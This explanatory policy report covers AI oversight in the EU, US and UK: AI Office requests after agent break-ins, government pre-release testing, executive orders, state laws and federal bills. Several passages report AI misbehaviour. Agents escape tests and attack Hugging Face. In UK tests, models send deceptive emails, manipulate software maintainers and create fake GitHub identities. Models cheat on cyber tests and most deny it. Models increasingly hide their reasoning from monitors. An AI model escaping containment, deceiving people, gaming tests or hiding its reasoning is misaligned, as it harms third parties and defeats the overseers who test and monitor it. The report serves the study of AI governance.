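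Virkkunen later told the Scientific Panel that the first requests had gone to the providers of the world's most advanced models (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). Their safety questions covered external evaluation, the monitoring of how people use models, and security, including the environments in which models run.

Such requests can come before a formal investigation, but they don't imply wrongdoing. Christoph had suggested in May that the Office write to all signatories soon after August, to find gaps before they became accepted practice. The Office did something close to this, and writing to many companies also made it harder for any one of them to complain of being singled out.

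The Office gave OpenAI and Anthropic special attention. According to Bot Mutiny, both had voluntarily given the Office documents about the summer's break-ins, but the Office found them insufficient. It then sent both companies requests for information. The Commission wanted more detail about the breaches and whether they had affected any organisations based in the EU, according to The Next Web's *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports* (2026).

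On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies and might open them in December or January. A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers. The Commission had therefore not opened a formal proceeding against either company as of 6 December.

This is not especially slow. The Commission opened its first case under the Digital Services Act, against X, about four months after the rules for the largest platforms began to apply. Christoph notes that none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, although some platforms took their duties more seriously once the cases began.

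### The research exemption

OpenAI and Anthropic were both testing their models when the break-ins happened, which a case against either company would have to address. The AI Act largely exempts such testing. Article 2(6), as quoted in gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act* (2024), excludes models developed and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Under Recital 97, the definition of a general-purpose model should not cover models used only for research, development and prototyping before release. However, such a model has to comply once its developer places it on the market.

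Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". In his view, legislators never imagined agents escaping from tests, and it would be "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting an agent into service.

An unnamed Commission official gave Euronews a different reading. The Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could do so if a model escaped and affected the EU market. The official thought this had happened with Hugging Face, which operates worldwide. Bot Mutiny reports that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

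Scannell's reading fits the wording better. The exemptions depend on what the developer is doing with the model, and they do not end when the model causes harm in Europe. The exception for testing in real-world conditions doesn't clearly help the Commission either, because the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody at OpenAI planned to test an attack on Hugging Face. The comparison with a virus also has a weakness, because EU law on genetically modified microorganisms regulates laboratories directly, whereas the AI Act exempts them.

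The Commission's reading would also have a strange result. If the Act applied to a test only after the model had escaped, the developer would have no duty under the Act to prevent the escape and could not know beforehand whether its test was exempt.

The Commission may have better arguments that don't depend on treating an escape as a release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on two OpenAI models, and apparently only one was unreleased. If the other was already on sale in Europe, OpenAI was no longer using it solely for research, and its duty to assess and reduce the model's systemic risks already applied. The Commission could then ask whether OpenAI had considered that the model might escape from a test.

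The last part of Recital 97 offers a slower route for an unreleased model. When the developer puts the model on the market, it must show that it has assessed the risks, and it would struggle to defend an assessment that ignored an earlier escape. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That argument is stronger if the same models or close successors later went on sale.

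The Commission could not impose fines under Article 101 until 2 August, after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, so OpenAI could also argue that a fine for the attack itself would be retroactive. The Commission would have a stronger case if a failure continued after that date, for example if a company still had not corrected an inadequate risk assessment.

The Court of Justice may eventually have to choose between the readings. If it agreed with Scannell, the AI Act would do little about models that never reach the market, and the victims of an escape would have to rely on other laws, such as those against computer crime. Rather than interpret the present text broadly, the EU could close the gap more clearly by amending the Act to require secure testing of the most capable models, whether or not the developer plans to sell them.

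### Too few specialists

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a campaign and research group, told Soares that only about 35 people at the Office work on enforcement. That figure matches the size of the compliance unit but leaves out the safety unit. The two units together had 72 people in July, half of the Office's staff. They also have other work, because the 2026 amendments made the Office responsible for supervising certain AI products.

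According to Christoph, the think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The two units would have 110 people if they received all 38 of the requested posts.

The AI Office's safety unit has 38 people, which amounts to between two and eight per company if 5 to 15 companies have systemic-risk models. That is enough to read the companies' reports and ask informed questions, but not to evaluate many models at once. A team that spent 20 business days on each of the four risks every systemic-risk developer must assess would need about four months per model, and by then the developer might have released the next one.

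Outside help would relieve some of this pressure. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, reports that the Commission plans to use specialist AI safety firms as well as the Scientific Panel. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also supports the Office, and Anthropic has offered it access to its Mythos model. But Christoph considers independent evaluators to be in even shorter supply than the Office's own staff.

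The Office has so few specialists that it must set priorities. Touzet wants it to concentrate on the companies with the most capable models and to look at biological risks and loss of control as well as cyberattacks. In comments to Bertuzzi, Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, warned against enforcement that is "headline-driven" and neglects fundamental rights. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, would rather the Office follow the priorities of the officials who supervise online platforms.

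These demands conflict less than they appear to, because different staff can handle them. The safety unit's engineers can test whether a model helps with a cyberattack, while lawyers in the compliance unit check copyright policies and training summaries. But risks that need technical testing compete for the same experts. Assessing discrimination by a model could take as much expert time as assessing an attack on a computer network, and the recent break-ins will make it tempting to leave discrimination for later.

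### Reliance on companies' own information

The Office also begins nearly every case with the company's own account, a problem that more staff would not solve. It can evaluate a model for compliance only if the information it has requested proves insufficient. Fines for misleading answers deter a dishonest developer only if officials have some chance of detecting the deception.

The Office has other sources of information, including whistleblowers, downstream companies and outside researchers. It showed that it was willing to question the companies' voluntary documents when it found them insufficient, but it then had to ask the same companies for more.

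Direct testing is a good way to address some of these doubts. If a developer claims that its model cannot find serious software flaws, the Office's experts can try to prove it wrong. But testing cannot show whether an agent escaped from a laboratory and the company did not disclose it. For that, officials need the developer's logs and have to know which ones to request. The implementing regulation allows near real-time transfers of information to the Commission, which might one day help, but someone would still have to review the information.

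Political pressure could limit the Office as much as either shortage. After the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different digital law in July, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened consequences. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Bertuzzi he feared Washington would treat enforcement of the AI Act as another attack on American business. Touzet expects the first three to six months to set the tone for years. A binding promise from OpenAI or Anthropic to secure their tests would be easier to defend in Washington than a large fine, and would probably do more to prevent another escape.

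## Government testing bodies in the United States and Britain

American and British officials have to ask a developer to hand over a model, whereas the EU's AI Office can order it to. Even so, they had been testing unreleased models for about two years when the Office got its powers. CAISI, the testing body within the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST's announcement *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

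Developers have good reasons to agree to government testing. Governments hold classified information about weapons and foreign hackers, so their experts can test for risks that a company's own staff may not know about. The tests require little from a developer and may find a flaw before customers do. A company that cooperates can more easily argue against new laws, and may hope to sell its models to the same government. It may also worry about what officials would do if it refused, particularly since the US government used export controls to force Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market in June.

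### Changes of name and purpose

Both bodies were originally called the "AI Safety Institute". Britain opened its institute in November 2023, around the time of its summit on AI risks at Bletchley Park, and the Biden administration set up the American one within NIST early the next year. In February 2025 British ministers renamed theirs the "AI Security Institute" and said it would concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks and weapons, and would not deal with free speech. Its research is still fairly broad and includes experiments on how chatbots persuade people.

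The American institute changed more than the British one. An executive order of October 2023 had required companies to tell the government when they trained models using more than 10^26 operations, and to share the results of their own safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which left only voluntary agreements. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the autumn of 2026, after Trump told federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The older abbreviation, CAISI, is used for both names.

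NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre's current mission as leading unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and looking for backdoors in foreign systems. The centre is also the industry's main point of contact in government and represents American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. Its small staff therefore both examine companies' models and defend those companies against foreign rules, which could be awkward if a test result supported one of those rules.

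| | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | November 2023 | Early 2024 |
| Parent body | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | NIST, in the Department of Commerce |
| Annual budget | About $80 million | $10 million |
| Power to demand a model | None | None |
| Publication | Research and some test results | Draft guidance; officials paused reports on model reviews in June 2026 |

The budget figures come from ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report that puts CAISI's allocation at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year to employ, $10 million would pay for at most 40 people, with nothing left for computers. UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff.

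CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. One lost the job within days of his appointment in April 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has filled in since then.

### The access agreements

CAISI's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from August 2024. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*, the centre has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026 it also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements let government staff evaluate models before and after release, in classified settings if necessary, and do joint research with the developers. Meta was not among the five.

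The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the first two agreements did not provide for any public transparency about the tests. A developer can therefore say that the government tested its model, but the public usually cannot find out what the testers concluded.

UK AISI works in much the same way, and it recently added a research agreement with Google DeepMind. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) stress in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute's access depends entirely on the companies' goodwill, and that only legislation could change this.

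### How a test works

When a developer offers CAISI a model for testing before release, the weights normally stay on the developer's computers, and the testers use the model through accounts. CAISI and the developer agree on who may see the results, how long the testers have, and whether the developer may see their questions.

The testers usually need more than one version of a model. NIST says that developers frequently provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards. If the version without safeguards can plan an attack on a power station and the public version refuses to, the testers know that the safeguards are very important and can focus on trying to get past them.

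To measure a model's hacking ability, testers might build an imitation of a company's network with known weaknesses, give the model access to one computer and record how far it gets over many attempts. For nuclear or biological questions, CAISI can call on the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from across the US government. Its members can judge whether an answer would help somebody build a weapon, which a company's staff often cannot do without a security clearance.

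The testing bodies report their findings privately to the developer. In 2025, for example, CAISI found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent could take control of the user's session and pose as the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say UK AISI's pre-release tests found dozens of vulnerabilities.

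This was an easy case because OpenAI had strong reasons to fix the flaws and could do so in a day. If the testers had found that the model itself was too good at hacking, a fix might have taken months. The agreement would have allowed OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards, postpone the release or release the model anyway.

### When a test goes wrong

Removing a model's safeguards makes testing it more dangerous. In July 2026, two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during UK AISI's cybersecurity tests (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models sent deceptive emails, tried to manipulate people who maintain real software, and created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

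UK AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important safety filters. It said the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours rather than 19 separate incidents, and it is now building stronger network controls and real-time monitoring. These measures are welcome, but a government tester should have had them in place before it connected a hacking model to the internet with safety filters off. The episode also weakens the case for giving several governments the same access, because each new test site needs its own containment.

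Models also cheat on tests. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models in one set of UK AISI's cyber tests cheated, and that most did not admit it when asked. A model that finds the answer in a file left there by mistake gets credit for an attack it did not carry out, so a score is weak evidence of the model's ability until someone has read the logs.

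### A chemistry benchmark

DualChem, a benchmark that Scale AI developed with CAISI, is one of the few recent American results that are public. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), it has 600 questions on subjects such as designing molecules and synthesising substances. Experts selected the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. The questions are realistic but ambiguous in purpose, since the same process could make something useful or something dangerous. Most earlier benchmarks in the field used openly harmful requests.

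Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the 600 questions. A typical model answered about 50 percent correctly, and the best about 67 percent. With that many questions, the margin of error on each score is about four percentage points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The models often rated the seriousness of a question differently from the experts. Even when they identified a possible harmful use, they usually answered. Refusals were no more common where the risk was high and the benefit low, although the researchers had expected them to be. The models' many wrong answers currently give some protection against would-be poisoners, but that protection will disappear if accuracy improves and the models keep answering as often.

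Scale wanted to learn how much a model adds to what a novice can already do, and the model's accuracy alone can't show that. The model would add a lot if novices with a search engine got only 10 percent of the questions right, but little if they got 45 percent. The laboratory trial with 153 novices is another reason not to rely on written tests alone.

Scale keeps the questions secret so that developers cannot train on them. However, Scale is not fully independent, because Meta bought 49 percent of the company in 2025. The partnership began in February 2025 and took 20 months to publish its first benchmark. The leading developers replaced their models several times in that period.

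### Published and unpublished results

Governments don't need an agreement to test open-weight models, because they can download them. The AI Security Institute compared such models with closed ones on hacking tasks. Two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

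Testing closed models before release also gives officials time to prepare for downloadable models with the same abilities. If a test shows that a closed model can break into a common type of hospital system, officials have perhaps half a year to get hospitals to fix the weakness before anyone can download a model with the same ability and run it without monitoring.

UK AISI also publishes trends across several companies' models, which lets it warn the public without revealing much about any one of them. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), for example, draws on its pre-release tests. Developers often use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. The institute found that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves the monitoring model less to read.

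CAISI has largely stopped publishing such results. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Trump administration officials told the centre in June 2026 to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented the president's new executive order. But the centre's website has an assessment of GLM-5.2, which came out in the middle of that month, so the pause may have started later or not applied to Chinese models. In August, members of Congress began asking about the missing reports. The centre still issues guidance, and NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft about measuring how much AI helps people with dangerous tasks.

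### Executive Order 14409

The order of 2 June 2026 gave the security agencies the leading role in pre-release testing. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told three departments to set up the system within 60 days: the Treasury, the Defense Department through the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. The departments had to consult NIST, CAISI's parent, but the order did not put NIST in charge of any of the work.

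The system begins with a classified benchmark that measures how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides how high a model must score to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give officials access for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" receive it, and then work with the officials to choose those partners. A bank or an electricity company, for example, might use the model to find flaws in its own software before criminals have a model as capable. A separate clearing house, led by the Treasury, coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes.

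The order allows officials to start testing a model up to 30 days before a company gives it to trusted partners, but sets no minimum. If the partners were due to receive the model on 1 March, testing could start on 30 January, but a company that gave the government access on 26 February would also be taking part. Officials could run a prepared benchmark in those three days, but would hardly have enough time to investigate a strange result.

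Like Scale's secret questions, a classified benchmark should stay out of developers' training data, but it covers only hacking. A model that could teach somebody to make a biological virus but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. CAISI can still test that model under its own agreements, though it has a fraction of the NSA's resources.

The order states that its section on testing does not authorise compulsory licensing or advance approval of models. Ten days later, the government used its export powers against Fable 5. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how such measures affect companies' willingness to take part. A company that fears the same treatment might cooperate, or it might keep quiet about a model's hacking skills.

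### The secret framework

The White House said on 3 August that it had completed its voluntary framework for testing AI models, but it did not disclose the document, the measurements or when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The next day, officials presented the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that it was still unpublished in September.

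Outsiders know about the framework mostly from people who attended the briefing or heard about it. Nolan reports that it covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but that a source said it defined neither condition clearly. It appears to exclude open-weight models. Officials from several agencies carry out the review, and companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready for release. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, and the developer's employees have limited access to it. If the report of limited access is right, the framework would restrict internal use of a new model for up to a month, which no state law does.

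Groups that rarely agree have objected to the secrecy. In a letter of 9 September, ARI (2026) and 27 other organisations, including the free-market Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen, asked the president to publish the framework. They accepted that some parts might have to stay confidential, but argued that the government was gaining first access to very powerful technology with no public check on how it used that access. They also argued that a framework known only to the largest companies would put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market institute that also signed, has called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

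The letter makes a reasonable distinction. Publishing the test questions would ruin the benchmark, and publishing the exact threshold might help a developer stay just below it. Neither reason for secrecy applies to the list of reviewing agencies, the rules for choosing trusted partners, or the procedure after a worrying result. The choice of partners is especially important because a bank with early access to the best model for finding software flaws has an advantage over a bank without it.

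In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that staff were already reporting to the White House informally. Some critics fear that officials could soften findings to please technology companies. Others think the change might bring more influence and money to the centre, which has a budget of only $10 million.

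### Britain's 17 days without access

In late 2024 the British and American institutes worked together to test new models from Anthropic and OpenAI and published joint reports. Two years later, the US government asked the same two companies to withhold new models from British testers.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), citing Politico in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share the models with UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. A senior US official explained that the developers were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". However, UK AISI had tested many earlier models before their release.

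Britain regained access after 17 days. The interruption was short, but a pre-release test can't serve its purpose if it starts two weeks after the release. The interruption also revealed a weakness that companies' willingness to cooperate can't fix, since OpenAI and Anthropic may already have been willing. A British law requiring access would help only partly, because the companies would then face contradictory demands from two governments, and they depend far more on the American one.

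Cavanaugh and Camilleri would like UK AISI to rely less on privileged access. They suggest that it help set standards for private testing firms, which Britain's national accreditation service could then certify, and that it do more research on verifying what AI systems and agents have done. Several other national institutes already use AISI's free testing software, Inspect. The two proposals are sensible additions, but ministers would not learn from them what an upcoming model can do.

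### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence relies on the companies that signed it to check themselves. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed it with President Trump on 29 September. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign it.

The accord gave no dates for its four commitments, but Stan reports that the companies agreed on deadlines with the administration's task force in early December. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force.

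Illinois will not require audits until 2028, so the accord could put auditors inside the largest developers a year before any American statute does. An auditor who stays for the whole year can also examine models that only the company's staff use, which a 30-day review before release may never cover.

As in Illinois, though, the companies write the standards and choose the auditors, and the administration has not explained how it will monitor any of this. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the lack of checks on auditors a giant loophole. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter rules on who may do them, but the criticism is fair, because "external auditor" could mean anything from a team with full access to internal logs to a consultant who reads the safety policy.

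A company that breaks its promises faces no penalty under the accord. It might face one in court, since a signed commitment with a date on it would be useful evidence in a lawsuit like California's against OpenAI. That gives companies some reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to write vague standards.

### Testing by consent

Voluntary testing is quick to set up and easy to change. CAISI and a developer can add a new kind of test by agreeing on it, whereas the AI Office has to consult the member states before it evaluates a model. NIST says it drafted the agreements with this flexibility in mind. Developers may also be more open with a tester who can't fine them. In informal conversation, an engineer may mention odd model behavior that a formal request might never have revealed, and officials can share secrets in return.

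Government access to models also creates security risks. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding sensitive details about models and software flaws would attract attackers. Compulsory testing would have the same problem, probably on a larger scale.

Voluntary testing works best when the developer and the government want the same thing, as they did with the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and much less well when a finding would delay a profitable release. A developer that expects a bad result can decline the test, submit the model three days before launch or ignore the findings. The Congressional Research Service lists developers refusing to take part, a narrow definition of covered models and reviews that are too short among the possible gaps. Bills in Congress would make some testing compulsory, but none has become law.

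Publicity could replace some of the power these testing bodies lack. America's road safety agency crashes cars and publishes the results, and manufacturers care about the results because buyers do. CAISI had a little of this influence until it stopped reporting on its reviews. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) argues that people should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith" without verifiable evidence. For each major release, the government could at least state whether it had tested the model, for how many days, with which safeguards removed, and whether the developer had dealt with the problems it found. This information would not help hackers, and a company that had refused testing would have to explain why.

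## State regulators and proposals for a federal regulator in the United States

California is the only state that can already fine a developer for breaking a law on frontier models. New York and Illinois will be able to do so from 1 January 2027. In Congress, members of both parties have proposed federal regulators with wider powers, and several of these proposals would stop states from regulating frontier models themselves.

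### State agencies and their sanctions

In each state an agency collects the reports, and the Attorney General decides whether to take a company to court.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General |
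| Can sue | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits 1 January 2028 |

If a large developer releases a new model in California without its transparency report, the Attorney General has to sue to obtain a penalty, because the Office of Emergency Services cannot fine the developer. The court then sets the penalty according to how serious the violation was, up to $1 million. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that amount in about 26 minutes. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be 600 times as high.

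Private parties cannot sue under the Illinois act, as Davis Wright Tremaine explains, so a hospital harmed by a model would have to sue under other laws. The act also excuses false statements about catastrophic risk if the company made them in good faith. To win a case over a false statement, the Attorney General would probably need internal documents showing what the company knew at the time.

The agencies have different experience. California's office mainly coordinates the response to wildfires, floods and earthquakes, but it also houses the state's cybersecurity centre. The Illinois agency prepares for disasters and licenses the use of radioactive materials, so it has some experience inspecting dangerous technology. New York is setting up a dedicated office inside a department that examines banks and insurers. None of these agencies has had much reason to employ people who can judge a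 test of a model's virology skills. Large developers in Illinois will have to pay fees and assessments, which may help the agency there hire some.

California's SB 53 has had little visible effect in court. The state's November lawsuit against OpenAI relies on older laws, and New York and Illinois have no comparable law to enforce before January.

In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws published by the American Enterprise Institute, John Bailey calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. This is a good defence of the reporting duties, but officials who learn of a danger from a report also need a way to act on it. None of the three laws lets an agency hold back a model.

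### Preemption

The US Constitution puts a valid federal statute above any state law that conflicts with it. Congress can also bar the states from regulating a whole subject. Sometimes it sets only a minimum standard that states may exceed, as with the federal minimum wage. But Congress has barred states from adding safety requirements for medical devices that have passed the Food and Drug Administration's strictest review.

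A president cannot displace state law by executive order alone, so the Trump administration has used other means. According to CSIS, a December 2025 order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would displace existing and future state laws. In 2025 Congress had considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation but dropped it.

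The states have left room for a federal replacement. California can recognise federal laws, regulations or guidance as satisfying its own requirements, even if Congress has not preempted those requirements. *Governing Frontier AI* (Tran, 2025) calls this "cooperative AI federalism". Illinois has a similar provision but accepts a federal standard only if it requires audits at least as rigorous as the state's. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) says it is unclear whether such provisions would reduce the risk of a federal challenge.

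The three acts share most of their definitions, so the patchwork of state laws is currently one of the weaker arguments for a single national rule, though supporters often make it. OpenAI has endorsed the common model as the basis of a de facto national standard and calls the approach "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Tran notes that the company had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. State laws could still diverge further, because Michigan and Massachusetts have bills of their own and, of the two, only Michigan's would require outside evaluations.

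Other arguments for a national rule are stronger. A developer trains one model for the whole country and cannot remove a dangerous ability for Illinois alone, so the strictest state can set the rule for people who never voted for its legislators. Some tests also need classified information, which federal officials already have. And one national agency could keep a team of virologists busy, whereas three states would each have to hire their own.

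States, however, have tried measures that Congress had not, most of which the moratorium would have prevented. A California bill vetoed in 2024 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. CSIS found no such requirement in the newer state bills. Legislators in California and New York considered compulsory audits but removed them from their bills. Illinois adopted them, and a federal bill now includes them.

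States also provide a second enforcer, since a state attorney general can still pursue a company that a president may decide to leave alone because the government depends on it. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media, asked for strong federal minimum standards that states could exceed. They warned Congress not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards".

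For catastrophic risks, the case for one supervisor seems stronger, provided that the supervisor exists. If Congress displaced the state laws immediately and the new agency took a year to write its rules, nobody would enforce much in the meantime. Congress could avoid this by letting each state duty lapse only when the corresponding federal rule took effect. (California and Illinois can hardly object to preemption in principle, since both acts stop their own cities from regulating in this area.)

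### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, published a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to a commentary by the Institute for Law & AI, the draft would have moved the testing body CAISI out of the standards institute NIST and had CAISI administer the rules on transparency and private auditors. It would have given CAISI $100 million a year, ten times its present budget.

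The draft also proposed preempting state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The time limit makes preemption easier to accept, because states could legislate again if the federal system disappointed them. Two other Democrats supported the draft, but the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

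On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four cosponsors introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that seven weeks from draft to bill is fast for Congress on any subject.

The FRONTIER Act would put a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in charge. A company's duties would increase with its revenue and AI spending, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Large developers would publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year, much as in Illinois. But the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, so a company could no longer pass an audit with a framework that promises very little.

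The bill also defines a critical safety incident more broadly than the state laws do. Its definition includes loss of control even if no one is hurt, so the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face would probably have counted.

The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to retain an "independent verification organization", a private body licensed by the Under Secretary. It would continuously assess whether the developer's precautions are adequate and could see unredacted records at any time. Precautions are adequate if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A private auditor would find this difficult to judge, because it would have to estimate both the chance that a model will help with, for example, a biological attack and the value of the medicines or software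 that the model might produce.

Suppose the verifier concludes that an unreleased model poses an imminent catastrophic risk because it keeps escaping from its test environment and is very good at attacking power stations. The verifier has to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days based on a preliminary finding. A final order needs a full written finding and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after making a new finding.

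The developer can ask for an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then challenge the order in the federal courts in Washington. A developer that ignores the order risks a fine of up to $10 million per violation per day, or up to $450 million for a single violation over 45 days, and wilful violations are crimes.

No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This would make it harder for the government to improvise restrictions, as it did when it used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5, although officials might still cite another reason, such as foreign espionage. It is less clear what would happen if a verifier found a developer's precautions inadequate but no catastrophe imminent. The emergency power could not be used, and the ordinary fines might apply only to developers that had failed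 to hire a verifier or had obstructed one.

The preemption clause would bar states from imposing new duties on frontier developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Despite the word "new", it is aimed at the three existing acts. States would keep their general laws, their rules for companies that use AI and their protections for children, so California's lawsuit against OpenAI could presumably continue. State attorneys general who opted in would receive reports and could enforce the federal act in court. This answers part of the objection to preemption, because states could still help enforce the rules, but a state that wanted stricter ones would have to persuade Congress.

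Trahan was working on revisions in November, so the details may change. That month, lawmakers from both parties also formed a caucus on AI safety (Wheatley, 2026, *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*). A caucus cannot pass or amend legislation, but it can help sponsors learn which provisions have enough votes.

### Proposals in the Senate

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, unveiled a package of bills on 21 July. It would create the first federal mandate for access to frontier models before release, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. Under the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), a developer would have to give the NSA access to the model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. The developer would also have to enter the model in a public registry.

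A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside NIST would work out which abilities make a model dangerous. Its members would come from several agencies and from outside government, and some would work for AI developers. They would have to disclose their financial ties and stay out of decisions that directly benefited them or their employers. There is a case for including developers' staff because they know the technology best, but there are so few leading companies that many of the board's decisions would affect a member's employer.

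Under Warner's bill, the NSA would test a model but could not block its release. A developer that withheld access would get seven days' notice to withdraw the model and hand it over, and would otherwise pay at least $100,000 a day. A developer that gave access on time could release the model despite an alarming assessment without breaking the access rule, because the NSA's security guidance would be voluntary. The NSA's copy of the weights would be another target for spies.

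In September, Warner and Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii, also a Democrat, proposed an AI Safety Board. Schatz argued in an interview that Congress had to set safety rules before something "horrifying" happened (Grube, 2026, *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*). Whether a board is better than an under secretary depends largely on how its members can be removed. Fixed terms would give a president who dislikes the board's findings fewer ways to change them.

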